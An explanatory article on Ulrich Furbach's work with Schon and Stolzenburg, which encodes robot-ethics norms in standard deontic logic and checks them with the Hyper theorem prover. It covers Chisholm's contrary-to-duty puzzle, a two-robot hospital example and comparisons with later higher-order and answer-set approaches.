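# Ulrich Furbach's work on machine ethics with deontic logic and automated theorem proving

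## Who Furbach is, and what deontic logic and theorem provers do

Ulrich Furbach is a retired professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Koblenz in Germany. His field is automated reasoning, which means designing programs that draw logical conclusions from given statements. In 2014 and 2015, he and two colleagues, Claudia Schon and Frieder Stolzenburg, used such a program, called a theorem prover, to find out what follows from rules about what robots ought to do. They wrote the rules in deontic logic, a logic for reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Furbach has also written essays for a wider readership with Ulrike Barthelmess, in which they are much more doubtful about written rules for machines.

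Furbach earned his first degree and his Habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at the Technical University of Munich, where he directed the Automated Reasoning Group from 1987 to 1990. In Koblenz he ran the Institute for Knowledge Media from 2000 to 2003 and later headed the university's artificial intelligence group. He is a former president of CADE Inc., the organization responsible for the International Conference on Automated Deduction. He writes on his University of Koblenz page that he has focused for many years on applying deduction systems to real-world problems. His work on ethics fits that description, since its new contribution was to combine an old logic with an existing prover.

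Schon, now a professor at Hochschule Trier, wrote her doctorate at Koblenz on description logics. These logics represent concepts and relations, and the group's translation of norms relies on them. Stolzenburg joined the work as professor of knowledge-based systems at the Harz University of Applied Sciences in Wernigerode, with interests in robotics and in rules that allow exceptions. Barthelmess contributed the cultural history to the essays and did not work on the logic papers. According to the author note at The Portobello Bookshop, she studied German and Romance languages and literature and taught at grammar schools.

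The relevant publications run from 2013 to 2021:

- 2013: Barthelmess and Furbach's *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, which went online in 2014, traces the Western fear of robots and asks whether robots need a built-in code.
- April 2014: in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, Furbach and Schon use norms to model how people perform in two psychological experiments.
- 2014: Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg's *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* is the main technical paper, with the full translation and two worked examples.
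- February 2015: Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg's *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* is a short version that keeps only the example of two hospital robots.
- 2015: Furbach, Schon and colleagues, in *The RatioLog Project*, report on the research project behind the logic papers.
- 2021: Barthelmess and Furbach's *Künstliche Intelligenz, quo vadis?* ("Artificial intelligence, where are you going?") surveys the state of the field in German, with a section on moral machines.

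### RatioLog and LogAnswer

The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded the logic papers through RatioLog, a project on "rational extensions of logical reasoning" whose main purpose was not ethics. The project ran from 2013 to 2017, according to DFG's *RatioLog*; Saarland University's *DFG-Project Ratiolog* gives June 2013 to December 2015 for the part that Stolzenburg led. The applicants observed that human reasoning does not strictly follow classical logic, because people have gaps in their knowledge, hold false beliefs or accept conflicting norms. They wanted to bring some of these features of human reasoning into LogAnswer, an existing system that answers questions asked in ordinary German.

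LogAnswer draws on a snapshot of the German Wikipedia. According to Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Cognitive Systems and Question Answering*, this amounts to 29.1 million sentences in logical form, plus 12,000 rules and facts of general background knowledge. No prover can search all of that while a user waits, so the system begins with quick tests, such as how many words a passage shares with the question, and a machine-learning component ranks the passages and keeps at most 200. The theorem prover Hyper (also known as E-KRHyper) then takes the question, one candidate passage and the background knowledge, all as logical formulas, and looks for a proof. A proof supplies the information missing from the question, e.g. that Ian Fleming is a British author. Because one missing fact can prevent a proof, LogAnswer weakens or drops part of the question and tries again when Hyper finds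 no proof in time, though the resulting answers may not answer the original question.

RatioLog added several kinds of reasoning to this machinery, including reasoning about norms. The measured gains were modest. A component that compares new questions with earlier ones raised the share of questions with a correct top answer from 58% to 61%. Ranking answers by how specific their supporting arguments are achieved little on the test questions because almost all the candidates were incomparable. Furbach and colleagues describe experiments with norms but give no figures for them, so the case for deontic logic depends on the separate papers about it.

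The project explains why the group never built a prover for ethics. Few provers for deontic logic existed, and Hyper was already the inference engine of LogAnswer. Furbach and colleagues reasoned that if norms could go into Hyper, any application that already ran on Hyper could use them too. Hyper had recently been extended to description logics, which made this practical. The three researchers later worked together on a successor project on everyday reasoning, CoRg, which ran from 2017 to 2021 according to DFG's *CORG*. Its premise was that a system meant to reason as people do needs more than theorem proving.

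### What machine ethics means here

Furbach and colleagues work on a kind of machine ethics that they prefer to call "robot ethics". It defines formal rules for the behaviour of agents (robots or programs that act) and then proves properties of those rules. "Machine ethics" can also refer more broadly to almost any attempt to make machines behave well. In Furbach's approach, somebody first writes the norms down in a language with an exact meaning. A program then determines, for instance, whether two norms contradict each other or whether obeying the whole code guarantees a certain outcome.

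Such a proof shows what follows from the code, but not whether the code is good or whether a physical robot will follow it. It also provides a reason for each answer. Barthelmess and Furbach illustrate this with the textbook inference that Socrates is mortal. A system that derives this from "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" can explain its conclusion by pointing to those premises. A neural network trained to recognise cats, by contrast, computes its answer from numbers, and nothing in the computation corresponds to fur or whiskers. In the same essay, they concede that statistical methods do clearly better at everyday reasoning, where the difficulty is finding the few relevant facts among millions.

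Other researchers have continued to work in this style. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a robot that works beside a human among safe and dangerous objects. A separate component, the governor, ranks the robot's possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which served as a test case "despite their obvious shortcomings". To verify the governor, the researchers generated every possible combination of labels on two or three candidate tasks and ran a model checker, a program that searches exhaustively through the states a system can reach. Hyper instead looks for a contradiction among formulas, without simulating a governor. With either method, the guarantee doesn't cover dangers missing from the formal description.

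### Standard deontic logic

The group chose standard deontic logic (SDL), the simplest common deontic logic. SDL extends propositional logic, in which a word or letter stands for a whole statement that is true or false, and the signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine statements into larger ones. SDL adds the operators □ and ◇, where □P means "P is obligatory" and ◇P means "P is permitted". Forbidding P means requiring not-P, so a prohibition is written □¬P.

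When is a statement of this kind true? One can check "the door is shut" by looking at the door, but no amount of looking will settle "the door ought to be shut". SDL answers with possible worlds. The phrase sounds grander than the thing, since a possible world here is just an assignment of true or false to every propositional variable. An interpretation consists of a set of such worlds together with a reachability relation R between them, where R(w, v) means that world v is reachable from world w. On the deontic reading, the worlds reachable from w are the ideal worlds as seen from w: in them nobody breaks an obligation that is in force at w. Writing w ⊨ P for "P is true at w", the truth condition for obligation is

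w ⊨ □P if and only if, for every world v, R(w, v) → v ⊨ P.

In words, P is obligatory at w exactly when P is true in all the worlds reachable from w. Permission then follows by definition:

◇P ≡ ¬□¬P.

An act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. The obligation to refrain from P, written □¬P, means that P is false in every reachable ideal world. P is therefore permitted if it is true in at least one of these worlds, and obligatory if it is true in all of them.

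Furbach and colleagues write the norm "you ought not steal" as □¬steal. Suppose that someone steals in the actual world w, that no one steals in another world v, and that R leads only from w to v and from v to itself. The formula □¬steal is true at w if ¬steal is true at every world reachable from w. The only such world is v, where ¬steal is true, so □¬steal is true at w even though steal is also true at w. The norm and its violation are therefore consistent, as they should be, since a theft breaks the prohibition without repealing it. If the rule were the plain statement ¬steal, the first theft would make it inconsistent with the facts, and in classical logic everything follows from an inconsistent set.

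The example works because w is not reachable from itself. If R also led from w to w, one of the worlds reachable from w would contain a theft, and □¬steal would be false at w. SDL allows such loops but does not require them, whereas a logic of necessity normally requires them because whatever is necessarily true is true.

RatioLog used the same gap between norm and fact for a problem unrelated to morals. Birds normally fly, emus are birds, and emus do not fly. If "normally" is dropped to state this in classical logic, an emu named Tom produces a contradiction. The project's researchers instead wrote the first statement as Bird → □Flies. Tom then "ought" to fly but does not, and the prover can check whether the observed world meets the norm. This stretches the word "obligatory" rather far, but it also shows that the formalism depends little on ethics, since □ marks how things should be and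 the user decides what kind of "should" is meant.

The truth condition alone, with no demand on R, yields a well-known system, modal logic K. For norms it has a defect. It allows a world from which no world at all is reachable, and at such a dead end □P is true for every P, much as every unicorn in an empty room is white. Theft would be obligatory and forbidden there, and nothing would be permitted. SDL removes the dead ends by adding the seriality axiom, usually labelled D:

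□P → ◇P.

Whatever is obligatory is also permitted. In terms of worlds, R must lead from every world to at least one ideal world, where the obligations in force in the first world are all met.

Contradictory obligations now become a logical error. If a code contains both □P and □¬P, the axiom gives ◇P from □P. By definition, ◇P is ¬□¬P, which contradicts □¬P. This is useful for checking a draft code for mistakes, but it is a drawback for anyone who thinks people sometimes face real conflicts of duty, because SDL cannot describe such a conflict without becoming inconsistent. Furbach and colleagues acknowledge that deontic logic has several limitations, and they propose as future work combining it with defeasible logic, in which rules can have exceptions.

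### Proof by refutation

Hyper establishes a claim indirectly. To show that a claim follows from some premises, one adds the negation of the claim to the premises and runs a satisfiability test, i.e. a check whether all these formulas can be true together. If they cannot, then the premises leave no room for the claim to be false, and this proves the claim. Suppose the premises are that the street gets wet if it rains, and that it is raining. The claim is that the street gets wet. The prover receives three lines:

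1. rain → wet
2. rain
3. ¬wet

Two variables allow four assignments. Line 2 eliminates the two in which rain is false. Of the remaining two, line 1 eliminates the one in which wet is false, and line 3 eliminates the one in which wet is true. No assignment is left, so the set is unsatisfiable and the claim holds. Without line 2, the assignment with no rain and a dry street makes both remaining lines true. The proof then fails but produces a counterexample, which can be as useful as a proof to someone drafting rules.

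Listing every assignment soon becomes impractical, because each new variable doubles the number of assignments. Hyper uses the hypertableau calculus, which builds a tree of consequences starting from the facts (here, rain). When a branch contains all the conditions of a rule, Hyper adds the rule's conclusion (here, wet) to that branch. If the conclusion offers alternatives, such as "wet or icy", the branch splits and Hyper pursues each alternative separately. A branch closes when it contains a contradiction, as this one does at line 3. If every branch closes, the set of formulas is unsatisfiable. A branch that is still open after Hyper has applied all the rules it can describes a situation in which all the formulas are true. Furbach and Schon say they chose Hyper partly because it avoids unnecessary splitting.

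The same procedure works for norms. Suppose the only premise is □¬steal and the claim is that not stealing is permitted, ◇¬steal. The negation of the claim is equivalent to □steal. Together, the premise and the negated claim require every ideal world to contain no theft and also to contain theft. No world can do both, and the seriality axiom guarantees that at least one ideal world exists, so the two formulas are jointly unsatisfiable and the claim is proved. The proof would fail in plain K, because a dead-end world satisfies both formulas. Hyper's input language has no signs for □ and ◇, so the group had to translate its norms into a description logic before the prover could work on them.

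## How a set of norms is translated and checked for contradictions

Furbach and colleagues check a set of norms for contradictions in three steps. First, they rewrite the SDL formulas in the description logic ALC, which is the only step specific to norms. They then convert the result into if-then formulas called DL-clauses, and Hyper searches these for a contradiction.

### From deontic logic to description logic

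In ALC, one describes individuals by the concepts they fall under and the roles (two-place relations) that connect them. If the individuals are people, ∀hasChild.Doctor is the concept of everyone whose children are all doctors, and ∃hasChild.Doctor is the concept of everyone with at least one child who is a doctor. The same notation works for norms if the individuals are possible worlds. A proposition s then becomes the concept of all worlds in which s is true, and reachability becomes a role r. The concept ∀r.s contains the worlds from which one can reach only worlds where s is true, and these are the worlds where □s is true. The computer scientist Klaus Schild showed in 1991 that ALC and the version of the modal logic K with several boxes differ only in notation.

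The group's mapping φ takes a formula apart from the outside inwards:

| SDL | ALC |
|---|---|
| a propositional variable b | b |
| ¬c | ¬φ(c) |
| c ∧ d | φ(c) ⊓ φ(d) |
| c ∨ d | φ(c) ⊔ φ(d) |
| □c | ∀r.φ(c) |
| ◇c | ∃r.φ(c) |

The translation treats an implication P → Q as ¬P ∨ Q, so s → □p becomes ¬s ⊔ ∀r.p. The group joins the translations of all formulas F₁ to Fₙ in a normative system N into one concept, φ(F₁) ⊓ … ⊓ φ(Fₙ). The ABox, the part of the knowledge base that states facts about named individuals, needs only one entry, which states that the individual a, representing the actual world, belongs to this concept.

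So far this is only K. The seriality axiom goes into the TBox, the part that holds for everything, as

⊤ ⊑ ∃r.⊤.

Here ⊤ is the concept that contains every individual, and ⊑ means "is included in". Every world therefore has at least one r-successor, i.e. an ideal world.

Furbach and colleagues count the TBox as an advantage of the translation, because SDL has no counterpart to it. A formula in a normative system describes the actual world. Adding the formula with a □ in front covers the worlds one step away, and adding it with two covers those two steps away, so covering all reachable worlds in this way would take infinitely many formulas. A single line in the TBox covers them all. Suppose a code forbids theft and also states that every burglary is a theft. If this is stated only about the actual world, it does not make burglary forbidden, because an ideal world could still contain a burglary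 that is not a theft. If it is written in the TBox as Burglary ⊑ Theft, it also holds in the ideal worlds, so burglary is forbidden too.

Norms can also go into the TBox, but they must keep their box operator, written ∀r. The entry ⊤ ⊑ ∀r.¬s makes the prohibition of theft hold in every world. Without the operator, the entry ⊤ ⊑ ¬s would mean that no theft occurs in any world, including the actual one.

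### DL-clauses and the search

A DL-clause has the form

u₁ ∧ … ∧ uₘ → v₁ ∨ … ∨ vₙ.

The conditions on the left are atoms such as b(x), "x belongs to b", or r(x, y), "y is reachable from x". The right-hand side may also contain expressions such as ∃r.b(x). Furbach and colleagues give the example d ⊑ ∃r.b ⊔ ∀r.c, which turns into

d(x) ∧ r(x, y) → c(y) ∨ ∃r.b(x).

The sign ∀r has disappeared because the clause already holds for every y. Multiplying out deeply nested formulas could make them grow exponentially. The conversion avoids this by introducing auxiliary concepts as names for parts of a formula, and it runs in polynomial time.

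Hyper then builds its tree of consequences as usual, except that an expression such as ∃r.b(x) makes it add a new individual, here a new world. With the seriality axiom this could continue forever, since each new world must have a successor. Provers for description logics therefore check whether a new world repeats an earlier one. Hyper is a decision procedure for ALC and the richer description logic SHIQ, so in principle it always reaches an answer.

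The group uses this procedure to check a code for consistency and independence. To check consistency, they give Hyper the whole normative system. If every branch closes, the norms and facts cannot all be true together. A norm F is independent if it does not follow from the other formulas. To check this, they replace F with ¬F and run the test again. A contradiction means that F was redundant. Furbach and colleagues consider the independence check useful when someone extends an existing code and wants to know whether the new norms add anything.

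### Two ways to write a conditional norm

Many norms are conditional. In SDL, "if P, then Q ought to be the case" can be written as □(P → Q) or P → □Q. The group prefers P → □Q, following the philosopher Franz von Kutschera, because P and □(P → Q) together do not imply □Q. An example is the norm "if someone steals, that person ought to be punished". In a code that forbids theft, the ideal worlds contain no thefts, so "steals → punished" is true in all of them whether or not anyone is punished. □(steals → punished) therefore creates no duty to punish, even when someone steals in the actual world. With P → □Q, the theft implies the duty.

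Furbach and Schon use the same form in their paper on human reasoning. This form has its own weakness. The arrow is the ordinary one of propositional logic, so the conditional norm P → □Q is true whenever its condition P is false, whatever Q is.

### Chisholm's four sentences

The choice between the two forms matters most in a puzzle that the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. The group uses a version about theft:

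1. Stealing is forbidden to a.
2. Nevertheless, a steals.
3. If a steals, there ought to be a punishment for it.
4. If a does not steal, there ought to be no such punishment.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that takes effect because someone has broken another. Most readers find the four sentences consistent and would say that none of them follows from the others. A good formalization should preserve both features. With s for "a steals" and p for "a is punished for stealing", the group takes three candidates from the literature:

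| Sentence | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □¬s | □¬s | □¬s |
| 2 | s | s | s |
| 3 | s → □p | □(s → p) | s → □p |
| 4 | □(¬s → ¬p) | □(¬s → ¬p) | ¬s → □¬p |

N1 is inconsistent. In an ordinary tableau the proof goes as follows:

1. Sentence 2 makes s true in the actual world a.
2. Sentence 3 is s → □p, so □p is true at a.
3. By seriality, a reaches at least one ideal world, b.
4. Because of □p, p is true at b: the ideal world contains the punishment.
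5. Because of sentence 1, s is false at b.
6. Sentence 4 makes ¬s → ¬p true at b, which is equivalent to s ∨ ¬p. The tree splits. On one branch s is true at b, against step 5. On the other p is false at b, against step 4.

Both branches close. Hypertableaux don't need the split, because sentence 4 amounts to the clause r(a, y) ∧ p(y) → s(y), which has a single conclusion. From p at b, this clause yields s at b, which step 5 excludes. Step 3 is necessary because in plain K, a world a with no successors would satisfy all four formulas.

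N1 is contradictory because it implies both that punishment is obligatory and that it is forbidden. The fact of the theft and sentence 3 give □p. The prohibition of theft and sentence 4 give □¬p, since the ideal worlds contain no theft and therefore no punishment for it. Deontic logicians call the first derivation factual detachment and the second deontic detachment.

N2 blocks the first route and is consistent, but sentence 3 becomes redundant. Sentence 1 excludes theft from every ideal world, so s → p is true in all of them. The independence check confirms the redundancy, because ¬□(s → p) would require an ideal world with an unpunished theft. The second route stays open, so N2 still implies □¬p. This means that the thief ought not be punished, which is the opposite of what sentence 3 was meant to achieve.

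Furbach and colleagues prefer N3, in which both conditionals have the form P → □Q. It is the only consistent formalization in which a thief in the actual world is punished in the ideal one. As they point out, N3 also fails the independence check, because the fact s already makes ¬s → □¬p true. This redundancy is milder than the one in N2, where sentence 3 is redundant whatever a does. In N3, sentence 4 is redundant only as long as a is a thief, and it yields □¬p, as it should, if ¬s replaces s.

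The more serious problem with N3 is that it implies both □¬s and □p, so in every ideal world a does not steal and yet is punished for stealing. Deontic logicians call this the pragmatic oddity, and Furbach and colleagues do not discuss it. It weakens their case for N3 considerably, because the feature they praise, punishment in the ideal world, is part of the oddity.

Both obligations follow from N3 by the truth condition for □, so any correct prover must confirm them. The limitation lies in SDL, not in Hyper. SDL only distinguishes the worlds reachable from a given world from all the rest. Sentence 1 is about the best worlds of all, while sentence 3 is about the best worlds still possible after a theft, but SDL evaluates both using the same set of ideal worlds.

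Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) later got the same results with different tools in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*. They use an older version of the puzzle, in which Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them if he is coming, ought not to tell them if he is not, and does not go. Three of their formalizations become N1, N2 and N3 if "goes" is read as "does not steal" and "tells" as "is not punished". Their tools showed that N1 is inconsistent and that N2 and N3 each contain one redundant sentence. The remaining combination, with □(s → p) and ¬s → □¬p, has both redundancies, so no placement of the boxes solves the puzzle.

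### Dropping an obligation once someone has broken it

To address such limitations, the group planned to combine their approach with defeasible logic, whose rules can have exceptions. Their reason was that norms in large databases often lead to inconsistencies in question answering.

In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) work out something close to this plan. They use answer set programming, in which a solver generates possible worlds from a set of rules and discards those that violate a constraint. An obligation becomes a constraint with an exception. For example, the solver discards any world in which Jones does not go, unless other rules prove that he does not. The three norms about Jones leave two worlds, one in which he goes and tells and one in which he does neither. If the program includes the fact that he stays at home, only the second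 remains. Applied to the thief, this method gives a world with a theft and its punishment, which removes the oddity. The choice between P → □Q and □(P → Q) also no longer matters much, because both become the same constraint.

Researchers disagree about what should happen to the original duty after it is violated. Gupta and colleagues drop it and think that a person would do the same. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) likewise accepts an obligation in such cases only if it is consistent with the known facts. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), which compares several logics for checking the reasoning of language models, disagrees: "Violating obligations does not make them vanish." This seems closer to ordinary moral thinking, since the thief deserves punishment only because the prohibition still stands.

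### Many logics in one prover

Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre drew a more general conclusion from the puzzles. In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, they argue that there is no agreement on the best deontic logic and that the right choice may depend on the application. Instead of translating one logic into the input language of one prover, they define many logics inside classical higher-order logic (HOL), which allows statements about properties and functions as well as about individuals. A proposition becomes a function from worlds to truth values, and the box becomes a definition:

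□φ := λw. ∀v. (R w v → φ v).

The right-hand side is the function that returns "true" for a world w if φ is true in every world v reachable from w. This is the truth condition of SDL, written in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so Isabelle's existing provers and its model finder, Nitpick, also work for SDL. The user can switch to another logic by changing the definitions, without rewriting the norms.

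Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, tried this on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data they have processed unlawfully. A customer agreement adds that they must keep lawfully processed data. In the test case, a company has processed some data unlawfully. With SDL, Nitpick found no way to make all these statements true. The provers derived a duty to erase the data, a duty not to erase them and, in answer to an unrelated control question, a duty to kill the boss. The researchers then switched to a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that has a separate operator for conditional obligation. In this logic the norms were consistent, and the provers derived the duty to erase the data but not the duty to kill the boss.

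The experiment is less damaging to SDL than it looks. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) includes the code for a later version of the same case. The code puts the box after the condition in the erasure rule, but in front of the whole conditional in the rule about keeping data. Apart from a restriction to protected data, this is N1, with s for unlawful processing and p for erasure. If the norms had been written like N3, they would have been consistent in SDL and would have yielded the duty to erase. The oddity of ideal worlds in which a company processes data lawfully but still erases them would have remained.

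The 2019 paper replaces SDL with system E, a logic by Lennart Åqvist that ranks worlds from better to worse. The formula O(q/p) means "q is obligatory given p" and is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. For Chisholm's thief, one can rank the worlds this way: no theft and no punishment is best, theft with punishment comes next, and the other two combinations are worst. The best worlds overall contain no theft, the best worlds with a theft contain punishment, and the best worlds without a theft contain no punishment. All the sentences are therefore true, and no innocent person is punished in an ideal world.

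System E, however, does not allow the inference for which Furbach's group had chosen P → □Q. O(p/s) and the fact s do not yield an unconditional duty to punish. In the ranking just described, there is instead an unconditional duty not to punish, because the best worlds overall contain no punishment. Benzmüller and colleagues ran three queries with system E: whether the norms have a model, whether a contradiction follows, and whether someone ought to kill a person named Mary. None of these tests whether the company ought to erase the data.

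A drawback of this breadth is that HOL is undecidable, so a search may never end. Decidable problems from simple modal logics remain decidable after the embedding, but the tools can fail on other logics. In one student project, the logic required infinite models, but the model finders search only for finite ones.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020), in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, claim to improve on earlier work, including Furbach and Schon's paper. Their system extends the logic of Carmo and Jones with higher-order quantification, and they describe it as immune to contrary-to-duty paradoxes. They have used it to reconstruct the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The criticism of SDL is fair, and Gewirth's argument needs quantifiers, which propositional logic lacks.

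### The state of the field in 2025 and 2026

Carmo and Jones's logic has an anomaly of its own, which Kjos-Hanssen (2026) derives from three of its axioms in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, using an example about exam grades. If a student's grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. In both cases it ought to be "A or C". One axiom merges the two contexts, so "A or C" is obligatory given any grade from A to D. Another keeps an obligation in force in every narrower context where it can still be met, such as B, C or D. So if an A is impossible, the student ought to get a C, even though a B is available. Kjos-Hanssen verified the result in the proof assistant Lean. A logic that is consistent in one test case, such as the data protection example, may therefore not give sensible answers in others.

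If a logic's definition in HOL contains a mistake, the prover will reason correctly but in the wrong logic. Benzmüller's *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) shows how to automate the proof that two independent encodings of a propositional modal logic agree, and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends such checks to logics that quantify over individuals. In the 2026 teaching paper, Furbach's first step, the correspondence between ALC and modal logic, is a by-product that takes one line to prove in HOL.

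Benzmüller and colleagues also use language models in class to draft formalizations, which they then check with the provers and Nitpick. In a draft of Chisholm's sentences, these tools could find the contradiction in N1 or the redundancy in N3 automatically. The person who wrote the norm must still decide whether □(¬s → ¬p) is what sentence 4 means.

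## Asking the prover what a code guarantees and whether a rule was broken

A code can be free of contradictions and still fail to achieve its purpose, so Furbach's group also used Hyper for two other kinds of question. The first is whether a code guarantees a certain outcome, which the group illustrated with a pair of hospital robots. The second, taken from a psychological experiment with cards, is what one has to inspect to find out whether somebody has broken a rule.

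### Two robots in a hospital

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, imagine an intensive care unit in 2020. One robot looks after a patient who is on life support but recovering. It could end the life support without permission so that five people on waiting lists could have the patient's organs. A second robot looks after a patient in extreme pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The paper proposes that robots should perform only actions that can be proved permissible under a code chosen by humans. If the automated methods do not settle whether an action is permissible, the robots stop and consult their overseers.

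Furbach and colleagues keep the two robots, ag1 and ag2, and leave out the story. With *term* for "ag1 terminates life support" and *delay* for "ag2 delays the pain medication", the four candidate codes are:

| Code | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → □term | ag1 ends life support |
| J* | (J* → J) ∧ (J* → □delay) | the same, and ag2 delays the medication |
| O | O → □¬delay | ag2 does not delay the medication |
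| O* | (O* → O) ∧ (O* → □¬term) | the same, and ag1 does not end life support |

The letter J is a propositional variable meaning "code J is in force", and the letters for the other codes work the same way. Bringsjord and colleagues regard J as a harsh utilitarian code and O as close to common sense.

Four more formulas grade the outcomes, from (−!!) for the worst to (+!!) for the best:

1. term ∧ delay → (−!!)
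2. term ∧ ¬delay → (−!)
3. ¬term ∧ delay → (−)
4. ¬term ∧ ¬delay → (+!!)

The prover treats these labels as ordinary propositional variables. Each grading formula appears a second time with a box in front, so that it also applies in the ideal worlds. The codes and the gradings together form the normative system N.

Does O* guarantee the best outcome? To find out, the group adds two statements to N: that O* is in force, and that some ideal world lacks the best outcome, ◇¬(+!!). Hyper shows that N ∧ O* ∧ ◇¬(+!!) is unsatisfiable. The proof is short enough to do by hand:

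1. O* is true in the actual world a, and O* → O, so O is true there as well.
2. O yields □¬delay, and O* yields □¬term.
3. Because of ◇¬(+!!), a reaches an ideal world b where (+!!) is false.
4. By step 2, term and delay are both false at b.
5. The boxed copy of the fourth grading formula then makes (+!!) true at b, against step 3.

This proves □(+!!). The proof does not use the seriality axiom, because the negated claim already supplies the world b. The axiom ensures that □(+!!) is not true merely because no world is accessible from a.

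O alone is not enough, since it leaves ag1 free to do anything. In one countermodel, O is the only code in force at a, and R leads only from a to b and from b to itself. At a, neither robot does harm, so (+!!) is true. At b, ag2 delivers the medication on time but ag1 ends life support, so (−!) is true and (+!!) is false. Every formula in N is true at a, and so are O and ◇¬(+!!). Furbach and colleagues report that further tests gave the same negative result for J and J*.

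N does not also show that J rules out the best outcome, even though J demands the end of life support. The grading formulas attach a label to each situation but do not prevent a situation from having two labels, so an ideal world can contain term, (−!) and (+!!) together. The stronger result requires adding that the bad labels exclude the good one.

### What SDL leaves out of the original example

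For their robots, Bringsjord and colleagues used MADL, a logic of agents and their actions that the philosopher John Horty devised and Yuko Murakami axiomatized. It has one operator for "agent α ought to see to it that P" and another for "agent α sees to it that P". Furbach's group replaced it with SDL because, according to Murakami, the two are not essentially different. Murakami does write this in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (2004), but on the ground that MADL's obligation operators are formally so similar to SDL's box that the same paradoxes occur. This makes MADL no safer from those paradoxes than SDL, but it doesn't show that one can drop the operator for action without loss.

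One problem with the replacement is that it no longer represents the agent, since "ag1" is only part of a variable's name in □¬term. The formula expresses that life support ought not to end through ag1, but not whether ag1 must refrain from ending it or someone else must prevent this. In *Agency and obligation*, Horty (1996) argues that what an agent ought to do differs from what ought to be the case about the agent's actions, and Bringsjord and colleagues insist on this difference for robots.

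SDL also has a single formula, ¬term, where MADL has two, one for a robot that sees to it that life support continues and one for a robot that merely does not end it. If a fault threatens the ventilator and ag1 stands idle, ag1 has not ended life support, but it has not secured it either. In the 2006 version, only a robot that actively secures life support earns the grade (+!!). This distinction seems to me worth keeping for machines that care for patients.

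The third loss is the assumption that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, which are those a robot ought to ensure that it has. Bringsjord and colleagues stipulate this and treat the duties in the codes as stringent. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, calls it the key assumption of the example. With it, the prover used by Bringsjord and colleagues can derive (+!!) itself from O*, whereas Hyper derives only □(+!!). Both groups conclude that O* alone leads to the best outcome, but Bringsjord and colleagues prove that the outcome happens, while the Hyper proof shows only that it ought to happen.

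Bringsjord's group later moved further from SDL. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a much richer logic to formalize a principle about when an action with both good and bad effects is allowed. Ending one patient's life support to supply organs for five others is such an action, but N represents it as a single variable and leaves out its effects.

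### Running times

Furbach and colleagues ran their examples on Hyper and on Pellet, an existing reasoner for description logics. The times are in seconds:

| Test | Pellet | Hyper, search only | Hyper with translation into DL-clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, code O* | 2.548 | 0.048 | 2.596 |
| Hospital, gradings in the TBox | 2.468 | 0.048 | 2.102 |
| Theft, formalization N1 | 2.31 | 0.03 | 1.749 |

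The group describes the two systems as comparable, and these figures support that. Translation takes about 98% of Hyper's total time, so the search itself is almost instantaneous. But the theft example has only four formulas and takes Pellet nearly as long as the hospital example, which suggests that fixed overhead, such as starting the program, accounts for much of the time.

Three tests of this size cannot show how the method copes with a realistic code. The hospital example has only a dozen formulas and is small enough to solve on paper. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a real application to need up to four million formulas, counting general knowledge and details such as the hospital's floor plan. In the worst case, the running time of such reasoners grows exponentially with the size of the input. All three timed tests also end in a contradiction, so they don't show how long Hyper takes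 to find a countermodel, which is the more useful answer for somebody whose code has a gap.

Translation also makes the formulas harder to read. Bringsjord and colleagues chose a style of proof that resembles ordinary human argument, because overseers must be able to follow it. Furbach and Schon concede that the auxiliary concepts make their DL-clauses complicated to read, and they do not print the clauses.

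### How much the guarantee is worth

O* is compatible with the worst possible behaviour. It can be in force at a world a where ag1 ends life support and ag2 delays the medication, provided that the only world reachable from a is a world b where neither does so. Every formula in N is then true at a, and so is (−!!). The robots have broken both of their obligations, yet the proof of □(+!!) is still valid. When Furbach and colleagues write that a code guarantees an outcome if it is "operative", they can only mean that its obligations are in force. A hospital manager would probably take "operative" to mean that the robots obey them, but somebody would have to verify the robots' control software separately to establish that.

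The people who wrote the example also chose the grades. With the labels (−!!) and (+!!) swapped, the same five steps prove that J* guarantees the best outcome. Before the prover started, the authors had already answered the hard moral question in the original story, which is whether five lives can justify taking one.

J and O* cannot both be in force, because together they yield □term and □¬term. J and O can both be in force, and their ideal worlds are then those in which ag1 ends life support and ag2 delivers the painkiller. Hyper can detect the conflict between J and O*, but N contains nothing about which code should prevail. One has to check consistency before asking what a code guarantees, because everything follows from a contradiction. Queries about J and O* together would "prove" both that they guarantee the best outcome and that they guarantee the worst.

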